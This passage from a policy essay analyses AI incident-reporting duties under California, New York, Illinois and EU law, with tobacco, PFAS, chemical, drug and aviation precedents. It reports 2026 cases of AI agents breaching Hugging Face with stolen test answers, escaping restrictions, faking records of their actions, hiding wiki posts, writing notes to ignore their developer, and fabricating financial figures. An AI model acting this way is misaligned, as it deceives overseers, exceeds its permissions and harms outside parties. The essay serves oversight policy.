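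AI looks most like tobacco in how its research is funded. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla suggest that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was in 2019 not so different from an imaginary large health policy conference where tobacco companies had paid for the event and for many of the speakers. They also examined the careers of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. According to Casper and colleagues, they found that a large majority had at some time worked for big technology companies or received grants or awards from them. At NeurIPS in 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers.

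A student who once had a summer job at Google counts as having a tie under this measure, and a tie does not show that anyone distorted a result. Technology companies also have a much better reason to employ computer scientists than cigarette makers had to employ scientists, because they need them to build their products. But the tobacco case shows that funding can do harm even when every study is honest, since a company can pay for research into every cause of lung cancer except smoking. The equivalent risk in AI is that researchers who depend on companies for money, computing power and access to models will study the questions that companies want answered. However, some industry money pays for research on AI's dangers, including studies that embarrassed the sponsor.

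The last feature is the most directly relevant to delaying rules. The public evidence was good enough for Congress to put a strong warning on cigarettes in 1966 without Philip Morris's memos, and to limit carbon dioxide without Exxon's forecasts. The obstacles were political. A duty to disclose might have embarrassed the companies and helped their opponents, but officials would have learned little new from it.

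PFAS were different, because nobody can set a limit in parts per trillion for a chemical that independent scientists have barely studied. AI is more like PFAS. Outsiders cannot experiment on a model that a company uses only internally, just as toxicologists before 1990 could not buy the labelled PFOA they needed. In one respect AI is harder to study. Scientists who suspected PFAS could test the water near a factory, but a model used only internally may leave nothing outside the company to test, unless it gets out.

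Evidence about AI has so far become public much faster than evidence about PFAS did. About 40 years passed between DuPont's first rat studies and the lawsuit that exposed them, while the posts on the German wiki became public in less than four months. That makes a delay on the scale of PFAS less likely, but AI also develops faster, and a company may train and start using a new model in four months. Officials who want to know how that model behaved in its first month of internal use have to ask the company, whereas in 1985 they could ask the National Academy of Sciences for a good climate forecast.

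## What must AI developers report today, and what do the laws miss?

Officials in California and the European Union can already make AI developers report some of what they know, and officials in New York and Illinois will gain similar powers on 1 January 2027. The laws treat incidents and model capabilities separately, and nearly all the duties are process rules. The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki tested the incident rules in 2026, and OpenAI may not have had to report either to an American state.

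### Four laws on incidents

The three American laws are closely related. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, then rewrote it to match California's thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the third law, SB 315, in early July.

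The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, Article 55 and code |
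|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
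| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

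Press accounts of the European deadlines tend to be incomplete. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* mentions five days and 15, for example, but the code has four deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

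The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day deadline goes further than the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists the harms that make an incident serious under the Act, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes one of them.

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that they don't start until its lawyers decide that an event fits the definition. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Neither state specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. That could matter a great deal in a case like OpenAI's, where nobody escalated the warning signs of late May.

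Under the state laws, only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for failing to report. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above that threshold. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum per violation is still $1 million in California but about $600 million in Europe.

Signatories of the European code also promise to look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users to report problems. California's law requires less searching. Large developers must publish how they identify critical safety incidents and follow that description, but they decide how hard to look.

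### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

Within days of OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the company was arguably not obliged to report the breach. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, but only California's law was in force that July.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so none of these three applied. The harm requirement also means that if a foreign government stole the weights of a highly dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt.

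That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its own developer. Arnold and Llerena break it into three elements, and the breach must meet all three.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring. In July this was uncertain, because although the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, this could be seen as using every available means to solve the task, and no public account showed whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence is now much stronger, because Casar wrote in the September letter that some agents had faked records of their actions, which is deception on almost any definition.

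The second element, that the deception took place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", is probably met. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

The third is that the deception happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy. A break-in with limited financial harm is much less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably say that the breach barely changed the odds of a catastrophe.

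There is also a case for reporting. The legal definition of catastrophic risk covers harm on that scale from a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's control. The agents did both, and someone who had thought this very unlikely in June should have raised her estimate of the danger in July. I think a developer could easily have justified reporting, but could also have found a respectable lawyer to support a decision not to report.

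The developer makes this judgement first and may be the only one to make it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no express power to demand a report or ask for more detail. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed a higher risk until they have the information a report is supposed to supply.

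Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. They also want developers to report any event that would change what governments understand about the risks, for instance because it was unexpected, revealed advanced biological or hacking abilities, or exposed a security failure. This rule would have easily covered the Hugging Face breach. But "unexpected" is a matter of judgement, and a company with thousands of odd test runs would need to know which to report. They therefore want an agency with the power to refine the definition of a reportable event over time.

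New York has partly done this. Its new office may adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including what developers must report after an incident. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53 every year, but only its definitions of who and what the law covers, not its definition of a critical safety incident.

### What a report has to contain

Even if the incident had been reportable, California would have learned very little from the report. The state's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already covered most of this.

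Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know to judge how alarming the breach was, including some questions from Stephen Casper, a co-author of the paper on evidence-based AI policy. They ask how hard it was to escape from the test environment, whether the prompts put the models under strong pressure to cheat, how long OpenAI took to notice and then stop the attack, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. The last question proved important because the wiki posts had started in May.

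The European form is far more demanding. A signatory's first report must cover seven matters, including the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any patterns that "can reasonably be assumed" to be connected to the incident, such as near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

The requirement to describe patterns might have led to the wiki being disclosed in a report on the Hugging Face incident. It might also have led to a dispute, because it covers only patterns connected with the incident, and OpenAI's spokesperson later told Reuters that the wiki and the incident were unrelated.

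### The wiki and the missed deadlines

The wiki posts fit the state definition less well than the breach does. It is easier to show that the posts happened outside a test designed to provoke deception, because the agents were apparently doing ordinary web research. The agents also discussed how to hide what they were doing. But it is hard to argue that thousands of messages on a dormant website demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass death, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report them to California.

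Judging by the wiki's logs, somebody at OpenAI seems to have found the posts by 22 June, and according to Willison's timeline, the company discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July. If the law had covered incidents of this kind, the deadlines counted from those dates would have been as follows.

| Rule | Wiki, if discovered on 22 June | Hugging Face, if discovered on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois, not yet in force) | 25 June | 22 July |
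| Five days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 27 June | 24 July |
| 15 days (California) | 7 July | 3 August |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a shorter deadline would have added nothing. For the wiki incident, every deadline would have passed before the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 9 to 13 July. Even under California's slow rule, an official would have had a report two days before the attack began. The official might not have understood it or acted on it in two days, but a 72-hour deadline would have given them two weeks.

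Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California. The moderator who spent June deleting the agents' posts could in principle have done so if he had known what they were. The office must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public.

### The report OpenAI filed in Brussels

The European Commission has not disclosed when OpenAI reported the wiki incident, and TNW points out that compliance with a duty to report without undue delay depends on that timing. Nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

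OpenAI has signed the entire European code, so its deadlines apply to the company. But the wiki incident does not clearly fall under any of the four deadlines. It was not obviously a serious cybersecurity breach, because anyone could edit the site, and nobody has shown measurable harm to health, rights or property. TNW concludes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting misalignment without a concrete consequence. OpenAI may therefore have reported the incident without having to, which would be to its credit if it did so before the press found out.

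The second doubt is whether the Act covers unreleased models. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased internal research model. On a strict reading, the most serious known incident of its kind could therefore fall outside the Act.

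That reading can be disputed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and Arnold and Llerena distinguish it from the unreleased model. A recital in the Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* also promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include the period before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act it is meant to explain. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which reading it accepts, or which models posted on the wiki.

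The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report in June or July. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since then, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the rules or supplying incomplete information. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

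The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report incidents. It published a template in November 2025 and, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company's lawyers may still worry about how a court elsewhere would interpret the report.

### What developers must report about their models

The laws on incidents would matter less if regulators already knew what the models could do. The state laws have separate rules on this, which require more than the incident rules do. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of internal use. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic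 risk assessments, including the results and how far outsiders were involved. It can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card.

California also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Because a company chooses which tests to run and may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, the ban does less in practice than in the economists' simplest model, where a ban on lying was all a regulator needed. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

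Developers do not have to publish test results until they release a model, and never have to if they keep it internal. Under SB 53, Anthropic could keep its results on Mythos Preview from the public during the six weeks of internal use, and could have done so for six months if internal use had lasted that long. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so no state law required it to publish the test results showing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, though these were arguably among the most useful safety findings of the year.

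For internal models, the law requires a separate and much less detailed report. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. New York's law improves on this by requiring the office there to agree to the schedule.

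The word "any" weakens this duty, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law also sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. The company's own framework fills part of the gap, since it must explain how the company assesses the risks of internal use. The company must then comply with that framework, but if it is vague, it will be unclear what the company has to do.

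In 2026, Kwon and Casper found that laws in the United States and Europe leave it unclear whether some internal systems are covered at all. They also found that regulators depend on the developer for nearly everything they know, and that the laws rely on assessments made at one moment, although an internal model may change from week to week. Quarterly summaries only partly solve this last problem.

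A useful report would answer the questions that Charnock and colleagues put to developers, such as whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. California requires none of these answers, so a company could leave them all out and write a short summary concluding that the risk is low. If the summary also doesn't explain how the company reached that conclusion, an official can't tell whether the assessment was careful.

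In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The law expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not expressly allow the state to share the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find these limits confusing, because the assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security, and a state agency can do little with that information. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) avoids the problem by letting its office forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies.

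The public will see even less, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws in all three states. From January 2027, California must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first is due in 2028. California's first report may be very short, because its law covers so few companies and defines incidents in a way that excludes almost everything that happened in 2026.

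In Europe, signatories of the code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, and hand it over if the AI Office asks. The power to request this may be the strongest in any of these laws, because it reaches beyond what a company chooses to summarise, but it depends on someone in the office knowing what to ask for.

### Government testers and private auditors

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's summary. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would let federal staff test major new models before and after release. The announcement did not include the text of the agreements, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the access extends to models a company never plans to sell, or what happens if the testers find something alarming.

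Arnold and Llerena suggest that American officials also draw on the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. They point to a provision of the EU AI Act that lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under a suitable agreement. American officials might then learn from the Commission what a Californian company's model had done, which would be indirect but better than not having the information.

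Private auditors are the other possibility, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on them. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

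Illinois will be the first state to require audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

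In that version, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and published what it should, not whether its models are safe. A company with a modest framework would pass if it followed that framework faithfully. The audit also doesn't check whether the company has reported every incident, because the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the bill from the duties the audit covers. An auditor might well find an unreported incident, though, if they examined how the company identifies incidents, which its framework has to explain.

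### OpenAI's own rules for disclosure

On 16 September, OpenAI published the disclosure procedure it had promised after the wiki story and reported six new incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*).

Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, go on a slower track with no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security concerns, legal obligations or the need to let others fix a flaw can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

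The procedure covers much more than the law. In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model in the Astra family kept notes for itself that included instructions to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another, a model searched the internet for accidentally leaked access codes and made up financial figures when it could not find the real ones. Neither incident hurt anyone, and OpenAI could easily have argued that neither demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public learned of them because the company chose to publish them, and a safety researcher can learn more from the 27 notes than from California's four-item form.

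But OpenAI decides what qualifies at every stage. Its own teams do the reviewing, its executives hear the appeals, and it has no objective criteria yet, although it wants to develop some with other developers, researchers and regulators. The company says it favours transparency when the importance of an incident is uncertain. That is a good principle, but outsiders cannot check whether the company follows it, because they don't see the cases it leaves out.

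The slow track, which has no fixed deadline, is the weakest part. The Hugging Face breach and the wiki posts would probably have gone on it because both involved other organisations. Taking longer over such cases is reasonable because the victim may need time to repair its systems, but these are also the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake. The earliest of the six incidents dates from October 2025, some 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

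Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulation. OpenAI could make its promises more reliable before then by writing its disclosure deadlines into the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so California's attorney general could sue OpenAI for missing those deadlines.

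### Employees, subpoenas and lawsuits

Much of what the public learned in 2026 came from employees who talked to reporters. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would have given most of them little protection, because the rules protect only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds strange posts on a German website by chance may not qualify.

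A covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. She must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The wiki would have been a difficult case on both grounds, because the law probably did not require a report and the posts did no obvious harm. Employees who are not covered must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

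The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. An employee who sues has to show only that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the complaints with directors and officers every quarter. OpenAI's board might have learned of the May warning from a quarterly report, although the attack came within two months, possibly before a report was due.

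Illinois copied most of these whistleblower protections. They take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Officials can also demand documents under powers that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission had sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena avoids the main weakness of the reporting laws, which is that the company decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. But an investigator has to suspect something first, and the commission began this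 inquiry only in the summer, when the worst incidents were already in the news.

California took the remaining route on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To prove that, the state will need to show what OpenAI knew before July and what its staff made of the security alerts on 27 June and 5 July. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, OpenAI may have to hand over internal messages that no reporting law covers. Lawsuits forced the cigarette makers and DuPont to hand over their files in the same way, but only decades after the companies wrote them.

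## Can reporting duties backfire, and what has worked in other fields?

A duty to report bad results can leave everyone knowing less, because a company that must report whatever it finds can avoid reporting by not running the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in a 1985 paper on product quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

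This is the main objection to reporting duties for AI, and simple arithmetic shows that it can be right.

### A test that stops being worth running

In this invented example, a developer is deciding whether to test a model for a serious flaw. The test costs 5, and there is a 0.3 chance that the model has the flaw. Finding the flaw before release saves the developer 25, because it can repair the model instead of withdrawing it later. The test therefore saves 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 on average, which is 2.5 more than it costs, so the developer runs it.

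Now suppose a law requires the company to report any flaw it finds, and that reporting costs it 20 in delays, lost customers and lawsuits. Finding the flaw is then worth only 5. The test saves 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average but still costs 5, a loss of 3.5, so the company doesn't run it and nobody finds the flaw. Without the law, the company would have found the flaw and fixed it, although the regulator would never have heard about it.

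Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, add a less obvious reason why firms test less under a duty to disclose. Without the duty, customers suspect silent firms of hiding bad results, including firms that never tested. If every firm obeys the duty, customers can infer that a silent firm has no result to hide. Firms that don't test then face less suspicion, so they have less reason to test.

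They conclude that either rule can be better for society. But their case for letting firms keep quiet depends on the benefits of good results. Firms that are free to hide bad results test more, and some discover that their product is safer than people thought, so customers who would wrongly have avoided it buy it. A regulator trying to prevent a disaster mostly wants the bad results, which stay hidden. On the other hand, AI developers can often fix the problems they find, which firms in this model cannot do, so discouraging tests may do more harm than the model implies.

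In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded more firmly that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes the seller starts out knowing no more than the buyer. They describe a homeowner who already suspects that there is water under her foundations. If she has to disclose a surveyor's report, she may not hire a surveyor, because buyers who see no report will assume her house is average.

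An AI company whose engineers suspect that a model can fool its monitors is in a similar position. In the example above, even a developer that put the chance of a flaw at 90% would lose 0.5 by testing under the reporting duty, but would gain 17.5 by testing without it.

The objection is weaker for tests that a company needs for its own purposes. If finding the flaw saved 60 instead of 25, the developer would still gain 7 by testing and reporting. A company that sells a coding model has to know how well it codes, and probably how well it hacks, whatever the law says. The tests at risk of being skipped are those with little commercial value, such as whether a model used only in-house would hide its mistakes from the staff. Unfortunately, outsiders can't run these tests themselves.

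### How to make testing worthwhile again

The same numbers show what would restore the test.

| Rule | Developer's average gain from testing | Does it test? | Does the regulator learn of a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Duty to report, at a cost of 20 | −3.5 | No | No |
| Duty to report, with protection that cuts the cost to 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report, with an average penalty of 5 for not testing | −3.5, against −5 for not testing | Yes | Yes |
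| Duty to report, with a missed flaw costing the developer 40 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Partial protection can be enough. The developer will test as long as it loses less than about 8.3 by reporting, so a law could leave it with some bad press and a short delay and still get the report. A duty to test works if the average penalty for skipping the test is more than 3.5. If inspectors catch one in four companies that skip it, the fine has to be above 14.

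The measure in the last row relies on liability, which makes ignorance more expensive. Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms always pay for the harm their products do, it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory, because customers know they will be compensated. This is less reassuring for the disasters that AI laws address, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure. But officials don't know enough to do this, and the testing rules they write are narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

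A law that only requires companies to test their models has a different problem, which is that the companies choose the tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, predict that sellers who control what buyers learn will tend to use simple pass-or-fail tests, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. So a duty to test AI models probably needs a minimum standard, and someone has to update it as models change.

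### Why lawyers advise against writing things down

Companies would have reasons to avoid finding or recording dangers even without a reporting law. Lawyers warn them, for example, that an engineer's email about a danger may end up in court. Casper and colleagues point out that a 2016 guide from FindLaw, a legal information website, says "when a lawsuit arises" rather than "if".

The advice has some basis. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California decision about a boy who was badly burned in a Ford Pinto. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown the car's fuel tank was vulnerable. If Ford had run no tests, the jury would have had less evidence against the company.

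Dropping reporting duties therefore doesn't remove developers' reason to stay ignorant. Casper and colleagues instead want the law to require developers to keep records. An engineer who writes down a danger would then be complying with the law, and a missing record would itself be a violation. They would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its rivals, so that sparse records would reflect badly on the developer.

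I find this convincing as a way to get records written, though companies could fill them with bland statements approved by lawyers. It doesn't make lawsuits cheaper, and their cost is part of what made the test a bad investment in the example. A law that requires records and also limits how plaintiffs can use a prompt, honest report would deal with both problems, but the limit may make it harder for people hurt by the product to win compensation.

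### Chemicals: a duty that needed an amnesty

The closest precedent to a reporting duty for AI is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976. A company must tell the EPA immediately if it learns of evidence that one of its chemicals poses a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, a history of the agency's work, explains that manufacturers had been slow to reveal such dangers. One example was vinyl chloride, which gave factory workers a rare liver cancer.

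Congress set a low threshold for reporting, but by 1991 the EPA had found that some companies were not reporting tumours in rats because they had weighed them against other evidence and decided that the overall risk was small. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) told companies to report a significant increase in tumours at once, without a full assessment of the risk. The same applied to a serious toxic effect from a chemical still at the research stage, even if the company thought that nobody was exposed to it.

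Under California's definition of a critical safety incident, AI developers must make the kind of overall judgement that the EPA told chemical companies not to make. An AI law modelled on the chemical rules would list findings, such as an agent faking records of its own actions, and require companies to report each one whether or not they think it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Companies complained that the fines for late reports were so high that they didn't dare search their old files. The law allowed up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a study reported one year late could in theory cost more than $9 million. The main objection to reporting duties is that they discourage companies from running tests, and here companies were making much the same argument about searching their files. The EPA denied that it had changed the rules, but it wanted the studies, so it offered a deal.

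Companies still had to pay under the deal, though people often call it an amnesty. A company that signed up by 2 May 1991 agreed to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company paying $6,000 per study reached the limit with its 167th and paid nothing for any more. If a company left out a study that the EPA later judged reportable, the normal fines applied, so a company in doubt about an old study had good reason to include it. In April 1991, the EPA also made it easier for companies with very large archives to get more time, provided that they sent in studies as they found them.

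Legal scholars later put the total at more than 10,000 studies and reports. The EPA Alumni Association counts just over 20,000 submissions under section 8(e) since 1977. If both figures are right, about half of all submissions came in response to one offer of reduced fines. Some of the 10,000 were probably trivial, given the incentive to include everything.

The amnesty supports the objection only in part. The companies ran these studies while the duty was in force and then failed to report them, so the duty had not stopped them from testing. But that may be because they didn't expect to be caught, and a duty that companies feel safe ignoring gives them little reason to avoid testing.

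#### DuPont's penalty

DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, shows that a company could still withhold findings despite a duty to report them. In 2004, the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report, among other things, evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The agency had learned of this mainly because Robert Bilott, the lawyer suing DuPont, sent it documents in 2001.

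DuPont settled with EPA in December 2005. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the company paid $10.25 million, the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, and promised $6.25 million for scientific and educational projects. The settlement covered the four violations in the original complaints and four more found after the case began. DuPont said that it settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

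The penalty was about 680 times what DuPont would have paid under the amnesty for one study in humans, but it was still small for the company. Nathaniel Rich wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016 that the whole $16.5 million was less than 2% of what DuPont had earned from PFOA in the year of the settlement. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an EPA official said the settlement sent "a strong message" to companies about prompt reporting. In 2010 DuPont paid another $3.3 million over 57 alleged failures to promptly report test results on other chemicals.

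So low fines for companies that came forward worked better than a record fine for a company that didn't. But the amnesty's low fines may have worked only because of the threat of high ones. The EPA had warned that it would actively pursue companies that stayed out, and a company that expects no punishment has little reason to accept an offer of leniency.

### Drugs: the regulator knew and doctors did not

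Under American drug law, a company can't avoid a duty to report by not testing, because it can't sell a new drug until it has shown the FDA trials in which the drug worked. It also has to notify the agency before it tests an experimental drug on people, so the FDA knows which trials to ask about.

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and several colleagues used the agency's files to check the medical journals. They compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients in total, with what the company or its researchers had published.

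| What the journals showed | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| A positive result | 37 | 11 |
| A result that was not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Nothing, because nobody published the trial | 1 | 22 |

Doctors could read 51 published trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared successful. The FDA's files showed 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs did work, on average, but the published trials made the effect look about a third larger than it was.

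The reporting duty gave the agency all 74 results, which Turner used to show that the journals gave a misleading picture. But prescribers relied on what companies chose to publish. Confidential reports about AI would have the same limit. They could help an official decide whether to act, but a hospital or bank choosing a model would still have only the company's account.

In 2005 medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 law required companies to register most trials publicly and post many of the results. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported nearly half of the trials that weren't positive, up from about a tenth. Registration probably helped, though the study can't separate its effect from a general change in what editors and readers expect.

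The FDA can also refuse to let a company sell its drug, which makes the system a substantive rule and much more demanding than a reporting duty. Trials take years, while a new AI model may be out of date in months. A government could copy the useful part without the veto by requiring developers to register and run certain tests before release and publish the results, good or bad.

### Aviation: protection for people who report

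On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots didn't trust it because the FAA could also take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA cannot punish pilots. Its staff read each report, call the reporter if something is unclear, remove the names, and send out warnings about hazards. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received about two million reports.

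A pilot who reports also gets some protection from the FAA. If she broke a rule, the agency may still record the violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. The limits are strict:

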